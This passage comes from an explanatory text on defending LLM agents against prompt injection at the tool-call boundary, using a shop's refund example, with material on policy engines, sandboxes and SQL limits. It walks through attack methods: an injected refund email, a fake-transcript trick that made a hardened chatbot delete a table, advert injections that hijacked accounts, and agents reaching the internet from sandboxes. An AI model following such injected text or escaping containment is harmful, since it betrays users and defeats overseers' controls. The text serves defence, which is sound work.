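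The shop can redesign its refund tool in the same way. If the tool takes an order number and looks up the paying account in the payment records, the model can't pass it the thief's account number. The amount is harder to remove, because a customer who returns one of three items should get only part of the price back. The model has to choose some arguments, and those need limits.

### Writing the limits as rules

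A policy language lets somebody state such limits separately from the tool's code. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program of that name that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool, sets conditions on the arguments, and names a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. In Progent's notation, a rule for the damaged parcel could look like this, where ACC-2210 is the account that paid for the order:

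```
allow issue_refund
when { order_id = "A1042" and 0 < amount and amount ≤ 40
       and account = "ACC-2210" },
fallback return "This refund is outside the limits for the order."
```

For each call, Progent checks the tool's forbid rules first, then its allow rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The 2,000-euro refund breaks the conditions on amount and account, so Progent blocks it, and the agent can continue handling the complaint. This decision doesn't involve a model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

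Progent's conditions compare arguments with fixed values or patterns, and its rule language has no way to look up a price. Someone therefore has to write a rule containing the 40 euros and the account number for this order, and another rule with different values for the next. Doing this by hand for every complaint would take longer than issuing the refunds.

Progent therefore has a language model draft the rules from the user's task, before any untrusted material comes in. As the agent works, the model proposes changes based on what the tools return. After the order lookup, for example, it might tighten a rule that allowed any refund on order A1042 to allow only refunds of up to 40 euros. But this model may also read the dishonest email, which could lead it to loosen the rules.

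To catch this, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ counts as a narrowing when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. If the email persuades the model to add a rule allowing 2,000 euros to be sent to the thief's account, the solver detects an expansion and the rule has no effect until it is approved. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

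The guarantee does not block harmful actions that the starting policy already allows. Suppose the first draft of the policy allows a refund of any amount to any account for order A1042, because the model had not yet seen the price. The agent reads the email before looking up the order, and the model rewrites the rule to allow exactly 2,000 euros to the thief's account. The new rule is narrower, so Progent applies it without approval. The guarantee holds, since the old policy already allowed that refund, but the shop still loses the money.

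Hand-written generic policies reduce this risk. Progent checks them first, and the rules drafted for a task cannot override them. The shop could use one to forbid every refund above 500 euros. The limit that depends on the order is better placed in the refund function, which can look up the price each time. The drafted rules then only have to specify which tools a task needs.

### How well Progent works

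Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as banking and managing email, in which some tool results contain hostile instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was running. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

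GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the policies in these tests, and Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the reduction in attack success came from the first draft of the policy, which cut it to 2.5% on AgentDojo without any updates. When a person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to check. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

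*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) is more reserved about Progent, noting that its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete hand-written policies, which are easy to get wrong. It also notes that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the limits. The solver alerts a person to such a change, but that person may still approve it. Shi and colleagues accept that user mistakes can undermine the system, and they exclude attacks that stay within what the task permits. For example, if a customer lies about a damaged parcel, a 40-euro refund to the right account would pass every rule.

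### Why approving a tool in advance is not enough

Even a thorough review of a tool before installation may not save a developer the effort of checking every call. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a review often cannot determine what a later call will do.

One example is an email skill, a package of code and written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The code sends whatever message the model supplies. The instructions in the harmless version tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while those in the malicious version tell it to copy a password from its context into the message. Because the code and interface are identical, a reviewer who checks only those cannot distinguish the two versions.

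Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a review cannot distinguish a safe version from one that leaks data, and an attacker can cause the leak, then a reviewer who never wrongly waives later checks has to keep them for both versions. Reading the instructions too may not be enough, because the attacker wrote them, and a method that predicts a skill's behaviour from prose can miss a rewording that changes what the agent does. Reviews still have some use, because the proof doesn't apply to a review that can tell the two versions apart.

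The refund tool is a simpler example of the same point. The shop wrote the tool, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. The harm comes from the amount and account number, which the model fills in when it writes the call.

### How PACE checks a call

PACE makes its decision immediately before a tool runs. At that moment, the actual arguments and the user's request are both available, and it is still possible to stop the call. It handles the 2,000-euro refund in these steps:

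1. **Freeze the call.** PACE gives the call a new identifier and stores a copy of its arguments, so the agent cannot alter them after the check. It also compares each argument with values seen earlier to record where it came from.
2. **Expand it into effects.** Using a description of each tool prepared in advance, PACE lists what the call would do, to which resource, and whether the change would last. Here the effect is a permanent transfer of 2,000 euros to ACC-7731. PACE refuses any call to a tool that has no such description.
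3. **Compare the effects with the user's authority.** PACE turns the authenticated request into a capability with limits on purpose, resource, arguments, budget and duration. It reads only the trusted channel through which the request arrived, so neither the email nor the model's own output can widen the capability. The transfer exceeds the budget and goes to the wrong account.
4. **Execute or refuse.** PACE refuses the refund. Before running a call that passes, it makes sure that the facts it relied on have not changed in the meantime. It then records the outcome for use in checking the next call.

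In addition to the effect check, PACE runs a path check that looks for ways untrusted or private data could have influenced the call. Two other defences, CaMeL and FIDES, also rely on tracking where data came from.

The third step requires turning a request into limits, but the staff member who said "deal with the complaint about order A1042" mentioned no amount. Whoever sets up PACE has to decide that this authorises a refund of up to the order's price to the account that paid for it. PACE's guarantees depend on that translation being correct, and a mistake in it would do the same damage as a badly written Progent rule.

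### What the PACE tests found

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. They report 79 columns of results, each for one group of attacks on one model. PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 columns and tied for lowest in 14. In the other three, the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks with the defence that beat PACE. PACE reduced utility, the score for legitimate work, by at most 2.92 percentage points compared with an undefended agent.

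A defence can have the lowest attack success rate and still let many attacks through. With PACE running, 30.77% of the attacks in one group from the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, down from 50.5% without a defence.

Progent did worse in the same tests than in its own paper. On MCPTox, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool descriptions, the most effective group of attacks against Progent succeeded 8.8% to 46.4% of the time, depending on the model. On another benchmark, PASB, the range was 62.5% to 80%. Shi and colleagues designed Progent for hostile data that tools return, so the attacks on MCPTox are partly outside its purpose. The figures are also worst cases, measured by a rival team that chose Progent's configuration. Still, a 1% attack success rate on AgentDojo is a poor basis for predicting Progent's performance elsewhere.

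Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search on 30 cases in which the attacker wanted something the user had not authorised. The search succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4% at the 95% confidence level. The search had 50 tries per case on a single model, a modest effort compared with that of the human attackers who broke every defence Nasr and colleagues gave them.

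The formal proofs apply to PACE-C, a stricter configuration than PACE-P, which these experiments tested. In PACE-C, a block by the path check is final, and PACE rechecks the effects of any call it has altered. PACE-P can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and it can apply certain repairs without a second check. It also lets through some low-impact calls, such as reversible ones with no outside recipient, even if they fail the authorisation or budget test.

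Results from a separate test on 1,167 cases suggest why the researchers relaxed the rules. They ran Qwen-3.8-27B with different parts of PACE switched on:

| AgentDojo cases | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check alone stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it also blocked most of the legitimate work. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the agent completed no tasks with the path check in place. PACE-C cannot restore what the path check blocks, so it is presumably about as unhelpful. The guarantee therefore applies to a configuration that few businesses could use. Even PACE-P halved the share of AgentDyn tasks completed in this sample, from 66.7% to 33.3%, so the three-point limit on lost utility does not hold for every mix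 of tasks.

The effect check provided most of the security and is also the easier part for the shop to build. It needs a description of what a refund does and a record of what the staff member authorised.

### Information that comes with a call

A tool call can arrive with information about who sent it and what the tool does. Some of this is useful, but most comes from a party with no obligation to be accurate.

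MCP requests can include the name and version of the calling program. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the sender reports these details and the protocol does not verify them, so servers should not rely on them for security decisions. To establish identity, a server has to check credentials on each request, because MCP keeps no session between calls.

Credentials are also limited because, as with Hardy's compiler, they identify the program that made the call but contain no information about the email that prompted it.

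A call may also contain a handle, which is an identifier returned by an earlier call, such as a shopping-basket number. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that, on servers that authenticate their callers, a handle is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. Holding one of Hardy's capabilities, by contrast, was itself the permission. The chatbot that gave out other customers' addresses in effect treated an order number as permission.

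Tools can also publish hints about their own behaviour. MCP defines four, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a hint is missing, the agent's software should assume the worst. In a March post, the protocol's maintainers explain that the software might skip a confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

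The maintainers acknowledge that "an untrusted server can lie". A malicious tool can be labeled read-only and still delete files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how software could use information that it cannot trust. The compromise was to call all such information a hint and let each program decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most programs trust a server because the user installed it.

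A hint can mislead even when the developer sets it in good faith. TicketOracle's tool fetched concert data using the type of web request meant for reading, so a developer might reasonably have marked it read-only. But it could also delete user accounts, because the administrative interface accepted deletions through the same type of request. A hint also describes the tool as a whole, so the shop's refund tool would have the same hints for a 40-euro refund as for a 2,000-euro one.

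A hint on one tool also cannot show what happens when an agent combines several tools. For example, the maintainers note that the risk of an email search tool depends on whether the agent can also send data out. They advise using hints for prompts and warnings, and enforcing any guarantee with controls that work even if a hint is false.

### Checking the model's stated reason

Some agents attach a reason to each call, such as "refund approved for damaged goods". The model writes this reason along with the call, so it isn't independent evidence that the call is justified, though it may reassure a reviewer. A dishonest email can supply the reason as easily as the refund amount. Even without an attacker, a model's explanation may leave out what led to its choice.

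Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose turning the reason into claims that a server can check. The model fills in a form with fields for the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted material involved. The server compares the fields with facts it holds independently, including a record of what the user's request authorised. For an amount, the rule is

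$$\text{amount in the call} \le \text{amount claimed} \le \text{amount authorised}.$$

No claim can justify the 2,000-euro refund, because no number is both at least 2,000 and at most 40. The server denies calls whose claims contradict the facts and sends uncertain or high-risk calls for review. It also runs its ordinary permission and effect checks and applies the strictest of the three results, so a persuasive claim can never override a refusal.

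Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. A system that accepted any written reason let through 62.5% of those 96, and it stopped the rest only because high-risk tools needed review anyway. Requiring a correctly completed form reduced the share let through to 57.3%, and comparing the form with the call reduced it to 36.5%. When the server also used its own facts about the user's request, the policy and the sources involved, it let none through.

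The zero is less impressive than it looks because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the scenarios. The test shows that the program follows its rules, but real attacks may fall outside them. In a related test, the program drafted actions but never carried them out.

Across the steps from 62.5% to zero, a completed form gave little more protection than free text, and the largest improvement came from using the server's own facts. The server may not need the model's claims at all, since it could compare the call directly with what the user authorised. In a small test based on AgentDojo, existing controls already kept all 12 attack proposals from running automatically, and adding the claims only meant that the proposals were refused outright.

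The claims are more useful against honest mistakes than against hijacking, because a hijacked model would make its claim match the call. Suppose a customer returns one 15-euro item from a 40-euro order, and the model correctly claims a refund of 15 euros but writes 40 in the call. An ordinary check would accept the 40 because it is within the limit for the order, but comparing it with the claim exposes the error.

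Models also have to complete the form correctly, and they did not do so reliably. When four models wrote the claims in July 2026, the server reached the intended decision in 71 of 96 first attempts. That number fell to 66 of 96 after the models received feedback and tried again. A shop that required such claims for every refund would probably have to send some valid refunds to its staff.

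## Generated code and shell commands

The support agent's script runner accepts a whole program, whereas the refund tool accepts only three values and can do one thing with them. When a staff member asks for last week's refunds by product, the model writes perhaps twenty lines of Python and the runner executes them. The runner would also execute code that copied the customer list to a stranger's server or deleted the order archive.

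Code is the widest crossing because a single string can do anything that the process running it has permission to do. The argument checks that worked for refunds don't work here. A schema can require the script to be text, but a program has no amount to cap. Reading the script first helps only partly, since Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for determining what a program will do from its text. Shell commands raise the same problem, as one line can start any other program on the machine.

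### Calculations that ran as programs

A developer can let a model's output run as code without intending to. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, had a component called LLMMathChain for answering maths questions. The model turned each question into Python, which the component ran with `exec()`, a function that executes whatever code it receives. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374*, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the component run any code. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

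LangChain fixed this in version 0.0.142, but the component had a second flaw of the same kind. It used numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, which passed its input to `eval()`, a function similar to `exec()`. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* dates the discovery to July 2023. A developer reading only LangChain's own code could easily have missed the flaw, because the dangerous call was inside numexpr.

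Langroid, another Python framework, had a similar flaw in an agent that answers questions about a collection of documents. OSV's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, identifies the functions involved. The model's text reached them in these steps:

1. The model fills in a form called a query plan. One field, `dataframe_calc`, holds a calculation to perform on the documents, such as an average.
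2. Langroid passes the text of that field to its function `compute_from_docs()`.
3. That function gives the text to the `eval()` feature of pandas, a library for working with tables.
4. The text runs as code inside the host program, with access to the same files, network and passwords as Langroid itself.

The form was well structured and the field had a harmless name, so a check of the output's structure would have found nothing wrong. A sandbox around a separate script runner wouldn't have helped either, because the code was never sent to that runner.

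Langroid 0.53.15 filtered the input by default "to tackle the most common attack vectors", added warnings to the documentation, and added a filter to a sister component that answers questions about tables. In February 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-25481* recorded a way around the second filter. One of that filter's checks returned a value when it should have raised an error, and some of Python's internal features remained accessible. Langroid repaired the filter, but in July OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) reported another incomplete restriction, with the maximum severity score of 10. With each repair, Langroid tried to separate safe expressions from dangerous ones but still evaluated expressions in the host program.

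### Five ways to limit generated code

Developers have several stronger options, described below roughly from weakest to strongest. This order is based mainly on how the mechanisms work, because researchers almost never test isolation and access control against each other on a shared benchmark, as Rashidi (2026) found in a review of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*.

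The simplest limit compares a command's text with a list of forbidden patterns. It adds almost no delay and catches some honest mistakes. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 such lists from public code repositories. Among the lists whose developers had apparently tried to block a given kind of file operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block it, depending on the operation. The patterns match only a command's text, and an operating system offers many differently written commands that have the same effect.

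The shop can instead allow a fixed set of operations. Its developer writes four reports in advance, and the model chooses one and supplies the dates. No generated code runs, so where four reports are enough, this is safer than its place in the order suggests. It is also less flexible, since a manager who wants refunds broken down by courier has to wait for the developer to add that report. The protection depends on keeping the operations narrow, because a report that evaluates a formula from the model would have the same flaw as Langroid.

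A restricted interpreter runs generated code but blocks parts of the language, such as the functions that open files. Langroid's filters attempted this inside ordinary Python, where code can reach powerful objects through harmless-looking ones. A runtime designed as a boundary from the start is more dependable. In WebAssembly, for example, code can't open a file unless the host program supplies a function to do so. However, many existing libraries won't run in WebAssembly without changes, and a bug in the runtime can expose the host program.

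Operating-system isolation enforces limits below the programming language, in the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The kernel handles every request to open a file or a network connection, so it can refuse a request whichever program made it. Containers, Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS all work this way. They run quickly, but someone has to work out what access each job needs. The code also shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. An extra layer called gVisor reduces that exposure by handling many of the requests itself, but slows the code down. Configuration errors are another risk. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which researchers deliberately introduced known container weaknesses, and capable models found and exploited them.

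A separate virtual machine gives the script its own kernel. To reach the host, the script would have to break the software that runs the virtual machine, which has a much smaller attack surface than a shared kernel. The virtual machine uses extra memory, takes time to start, and requires moving files in and out. Start-up time is now a minor problem, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the sandbox service E2B boots a stripped-down machine in under 200 milliseconds. The shop could start a new one for every report.

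The virtual machine should also start with no network access. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) separates protecting the host from protecting the data inside the sandbox. A virtual machine with open internet access keeps a hostile script away from the shop's server, but the script can still upload every file the shop has placed inside.

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in one. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, Claude Code's operating-system sandbox was optional in July 2026, and Aider and OpenClaw had none.

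### Limit the effect, whatever the command

Command lists fail because a command's name doesn't reliably predict its effect. Limits should instead apply to effects, such as reading a particular file or contacting a particular address. If the kernel blocks access to the file that holds the payment key, for example, nobody has to list the commands that could read it.

An agent can also produce an effect indirectly, for example by writing a script in one step and running it in the next, so that the final command names only the script. *ActPlane* (2026) tests this case along with direct tool calls and effects hidden in a harmless-looking supporting file. It attaches labels inside the kernel and passes them on when one process starts another, so it can recognise a forbidden effect however the agent caused it. *Permission Denied* (2026) takes a related approach to testing coding agents, restricting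 network access, files and privileges for the whole environment, including any process the agent starts.

### Haven: finding out what a tool can touch

A policy about effects requires knowing which effects a tool has, and the tool's description may not reveal them. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool described as writing text to a file. Its code also sends usage statistics over the network, which could leak information about a private project. Their paper leaves the proposed design unnamed, but its file name is Haven. The design has three parts:

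1. **A summary of the code.** Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyses its code and lists the kinds of effect it could have. For the file tool, this synopsis includes writing to disk and sending data over the network. The analysis doesn't involve a language model.
2. **Small sandboxes.** The tool's developer wraps each effect in its own sandbox, which checks the actual file name or address just before the effect happens. A second analysis confirms that no effect lacks a wrapper and that the tool can't change the wrapper's settings.
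3. **A policy check.** When the model requests a call, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It can refuse the call, allow it, or send settings for that call alone, such as permission to write only inside the project folder.

Neither the analysis nor the sandboxes would be enough alone. The analysis covers every possible run, so it must treat any tool that accepts a file name as one that could write anywhere. A sandbox works with the actual file name, but an untrusted developer might leave the sandbox out.

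Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded coding sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. A fixed sandbox around the whole tool server blocked a configuration change that the user wanted but allowed the hidden statistics and the upload of a secret key. Code analysis alone blocked every harmful version, but also some legitimate file writes. The combined design handled all six cases correctly. Six cases are enough to demonstrate the idea, but the researchers supplied the right policy each time.

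The prototype works on tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. It would probably raise more false alarms on Python and JavaScript, which many tool developers use. The analysis also doesn't cover databases, web services or shell commands.

For the shop, Haven suits the refund tool better than the script runner. Analyzing the runner's code would show only that it runs scripts, which could do anything. The prototype handles such cases with a stronger sandbox. It makes all file changes temporary, checks them against the policy when the process ends, and sends network requests through a proxy that allows only listed domains.

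### Permissions that lapse

A sandbox usually keeps the same limits for a whole task, even though the agent may need a particular file for only a few minutes. The title of *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) refers to access that outlasts its purpose. The paper describes PORTICO, a program that withdraws such access.

In the paper's main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout option that affects two source files. At the start, it can edit the first file and run that file's tests. To open the second, it must request access, which PORTICO grants only if a contract written before the task lists that file as one the agent may need. The contract doesn't list the project's packaging notes, so PORTICO refuses access to them whatever reason the agent gives.

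A successful request produces a handle, an identifier tied to one resource, one kind of effect and one period. It works like Hardy's capability with an expiry condition. The handle lapses when the relevant tests pass or that part of the task ends. PORTICO accepts signals of these events only from trusted software or an authenticated person, so the handle does not lapse just because the agent writes that a step is complete.

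Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent then tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed them. In a separate test of six late writes, PORTICO executed none and the other version executed all of them. The design should produce this split, so the tests confirm that revocation works but don't estimate how often agents would misuse old permissions.

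Tighter control made the agents less successful. Over 37 coding tasks with five runs each, they completed 87% of runs under PORTICO, compared with 97% under a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. When they had no way to request more access, they completed 21%. In another set of 42 combinations of task and model, PORTICO completed 31, and the version that didn't revoke access completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew access too early or gave the agent no trusted way to regain it, and some agents didn't ask again.

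PORTICO recorded no forbidden effects in the main tests, but the contracts that set the rules were also used to score the results, so a contract that allowed too much would have produced the same result. On 14 tasks in real open-source projects, even agents with full access caused no forbidden effects, so those tests show only that PORTICO can work with real code. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write.

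### A sandbox for the report script

The support agent's report is a simpler job than repairing software, because the shop knows in advance what a refund report needs. It can run each script in a new virtual machine with these permissions:

| Resource | What the script can use | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One read-only export of last week's refunds, without customer names or account numbers, and one empty output folder | Customer records, saved notes, and the agent's code and settings |
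| Network addresses | None | The internet, the payment service and the shop's other machines |
| Credentials | None | The payment key, database password and email login |

Code written by the shop's developer queries the database and creates the export before the virtual machine starts, so the script needs no database password. If a report needs exchange rates, the same code can download them and add them to the export.

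Some scripts may still need to call a service that requires a key. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs each job in its own virtual machine and lets the agent use credentials without putting them inside the machine. The shop could do the same with a small program outside the virtual machine that adds the key to approved requests. A hostile script could still misuse the service while the script was running, but it couldn't copy the key and use it later.

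PORTICO's idea of expiry is easy to apply here. When the script finishes, or after one minute if it is still running, the host copies out one report file and destroys the virtual machine. The next script starts with none of the previous one's files or permissions.

### What can still leave the sandbox

Suppose the dishonest email completely controls the script. The script can't send the refund data anywhere, but it can write a false report, perhaps one that leaves out the 2,000-euro refund. Isolation can't prevent this because the script must be able to write the report. The shop could compare the report's total with one that the shop's own code calculates from the database.

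Private data can leave the same way. If the export included account numbers, a script could copy them into the report, and the agent might later email that report. The shop can reduce this risk by leaving account numbers out of the export, and a check on outgoing mail could catch any private data that remains.

A file can also become dangerous after it leaves the sandbox. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research that Pillar Security published in July 2026. A coding agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file, which a trusted program outside later read and ran a command as a result. The shop should accept only a plain table of the expected size and keep it out of any folder where other software looks for scripts or settings.

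Every network exception adds software that may have its own flaws. In October 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a fault in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product. The security company AIR found that an agent could use the fault to send data to unapproved destinations. *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026) describes an OpenAI test environment whose only permitted network path was an internal proxy for software packages. The agent under test still reached the internet, and Prasakis cites the case as an example of how hard powerful agents are to contain.

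The permissions themselves may be wrong. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers relied on an honest policy author, and that none dealt with mistakes in the policy. If the shop's developer connects the folder of customer records to the virtual machine instead of the refund export, the script can read every customer's record without breaking any rules.

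## Database queries and changes to records

The report script never needs the database, because the shop's own code prepares an export for it. But the support agent has to look up orders as questions arrive and sometimes change a record, for example to mark a parcel as damaged. The developer could write a function for each task or let the model write its own SQL queries, which would also cover questions nobody planned for.

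SQL is a narrower language than Python. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that running SQL requires less sandboxing than running Python, partly because databases have their own access rights. But a single line of SQL can still copy or delete a whole customer table.

### From a question to a statement

Text-to-SQL software turns a question in ordinary language into a query. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the task as finding

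$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S),$$

the most probable query $Q$ given the question $q$ and the schema $S$, which lists the database's tables and columns. For "How many orders were placed in 2023?", the result would be `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. The formula has no term for who is asking or what that person may see.

In a typical system, the agent's software puts a question and the database schema into a prompt, and the model writes a query. The software extracts the query, runs it under the application's database account and returns the results to the model, as with any other tool call. The model's output crosses the trust boundary when the software runs the query, because the database receives a valid statement from an account it trusts.

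Parameterised queries don't protect this crossing, because they only work when the developer has written the structure in advance, with a slot for each value:

```sql
SELECT status, price FROM orders WHERE order_id = $1;
```

If a query takes the order number as a parameter and a customer enters `A1042' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for an order with that exact number and finds none. Parameters don't give this protection when the model writes the whole statement, because the model also chooses the tables, columns and conditions. An email could lead it to write `SELECT email FROM customers`, which takes no parameters.

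Queries also go wrong without an attacker. The best published result Dave and colleagues found on BIRD, a benchmark built on 95 real databases, was 81.67% correct. The shop's questions would usually be easier, but a wrong query can run without an error and return a plausible number.

### What hardened prompts failed to stop

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that Pedro, Carreira and colleagues made in 2023 on a chatbot they had built with LangChain and GPT-3.5 for a job-advert website. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard. The researchers ran each attack 30 times on a version limited to one query per question and, where possible, on an agent that could run several.

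| Attack | Prompt | Success, one query | Success, several queries | Defence that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Default | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
| Change a record | Default | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
| Copy out a table | Default | 100% | 100% | Rewriting the query, or loading the user's data in advance |
| Delete a table | Hardened | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
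| Read another user's data | Hardened | 100% | 100% | Rewriting the query, or loading the user's data in advance |
| Plant a false answer in an advert | Hardened | 100% | 60% | Second model that screens results |
| Plant an advert that changes a user's email address | Hardened | Not possible | 100% | Read-only role, or second model |

With the default prompt, an attacker could change the database just by asking the chatbot to do it. Pedro and colleagues then told the model to write only read queries and to answer "REFUSE" to any request for a change. This stopped a plain request to ignore the instructions and delete the table. It failed when the message contained an invented transcript, in which the chatbot had already deleted the table, followed by the same request. The model continued the pattern in the transcript and wrote the query to delete the table.

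Another instruction restricted answers to the logged-in user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the user number to be both 1 and 2, so it returned nothing. The attacker got around the restriction by claiming to be user 2.

The last two attacks in the table were indirect. The attacker put text in a job advert, and it had no effect until another user asked the chatbot about jobs. One advert made the chatbot answer that there were no jobs. The other made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. Changing the address could let the attacker take over the account.

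Four other capable models were also vulnerable, although GPT-4 resisted the email-address attack. All of these models are now obsolete, and current ones would probably refuse most of the requests. The results for the defences are less dated. A read-only role stopped every attack that changed or deleted records, regardless of what the model wrote. The second model added about 0.4 seconds per check, compared with 1.87 milliseconds for rewriting a query, and Pedro and colleagues consider it only a partial defence because an attacker can inject instructions into it too.

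### Harm from permitted queries

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested 14 attack techniques on six systems, including Databricks Genie and BigQuery, that analyse company data over many steps. They found substantial weaknesses. Several of the problems they describe can arise even when the database permits every query.

If an agent connects to the database through a shared account with broader rights than the person using the agent, the database checks the account's rights when it should check the person's, as the operating system did with Hardy's compiler.

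Answers that are harmless on their own can reveal restricted data when combined. Suppose a staff member is allowed to see sales totals but not individual purchases. The agent gives the total for all twelve customers in a village, then the total for the eleven who live outside one particular street. Subtracting the second total from the first reveals what the twelfth customer spent.

A query can also do damage by using too many computing resources. Wang and colleagues explain that a few skewed values planted in a column used to join tables can increase the work a query requires by orders of magnitude. The agent can't predict this, and the query may use up resources other users need.

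False data is another risk. In one example, an attacker plants a file with an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5, and the agent follows that instruction instead of the database's own definition of revenue.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which the model writes the query and the analysis code without seeing any database contents, and ordinary software runs them and displays the results. Instructions hidden in a record therefore never reach the model. But the query can still disclose private data, and the agent can't use one result to decide what to look up next.

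### Limits on the order table

The shop's `orders` table has one row per order, with columns for the order number, customer number, date, price, status, amount already refunded, and paying account.

If a fixed set of questions is enough, the developer can write the queries as templates, and the model picks one and supplies the order number. Parameterised queries then work as intended, because the model no longer writes the query's structure. The template can also require a matching customer number, which the shop's code fills in. That check would have stopped the chatbot from giving out other customers' addresses.

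The model's queries can run under a read-only account. Pedro and colleagues use two database connections, one for the chatbot and one with full rights for the rest of the application. The restriction has to be a database permission, because a filter that checks how a statement begins is easy to bypass. In PostgreSQL, a statement that starts with `WITH` and looks like a read can contain a deletion.

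A read-only account can still read every customer's orders, so the shop also needs row-level rules. Pedro and colleagues wrote a program that rewrites each query to cover only the rows the user may see. For customer 58, `SELECT price FROM orders` becomes:

```sql
SELECT price FROM (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 58
) AS visible_orders;
```

The customer number must come from the shop's login system or another verified source, never from the text of an email. Developers often have PostgreSQL's own row-level rules read the customer number from a session setting, but a query written by the model can change that setting by calling `set_config`, even from a read-only account. Having the rewriting program put the number directly into the query avoids this, as long as the program recognises every way of referring to the table.

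When the agent needs to change records, the shop can limit how many rows each statement affects. Its code runs the statement inside a transaction, a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. The code then checks how many rows changed and cancels the transaction if there were more than expected. The same step can produce a preview of the old and new values for someone to check. A time limit on each statement stops queries that run too long.

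Soft deletion limits the damage when a harmful deletion gets through. It marks a record as deleted and hides it but keeps the data for a set period. The agent's account isn't allowed to remove rows permanently. To undo mistaken updates, the shop also needs earlier versions of its records or a backup that it has tried restoring.

### One faulty query

Suppose a staff member asks the agent to mark order A1042, which belongs to customer 58, as damaged. The agent has read the dishonest email, and the model writes:

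```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'damaged', paid_from = 'ACC-7731'
WHERE customer_id = 58 OR order_date >= '2026-12-01';
```

The account number is the most dangerous part. If the refund function looks up the paying account in this table, it will find the thief's account, so this statement would defeat the account check on every order it changed.

| Part of the query | What goes wrong | What catches it |
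|---|---|---|
| `paid_from = 'ACC-7731'` | Later refunds go to the thief | Permission to update only the `status` column |
| `OR order_date >= '2026-12-01'` | Other customers' recent orders change | A row-level rule for customer 58 |
| `customer_id = 58` | All of this customer's orders change | A limit of one row |
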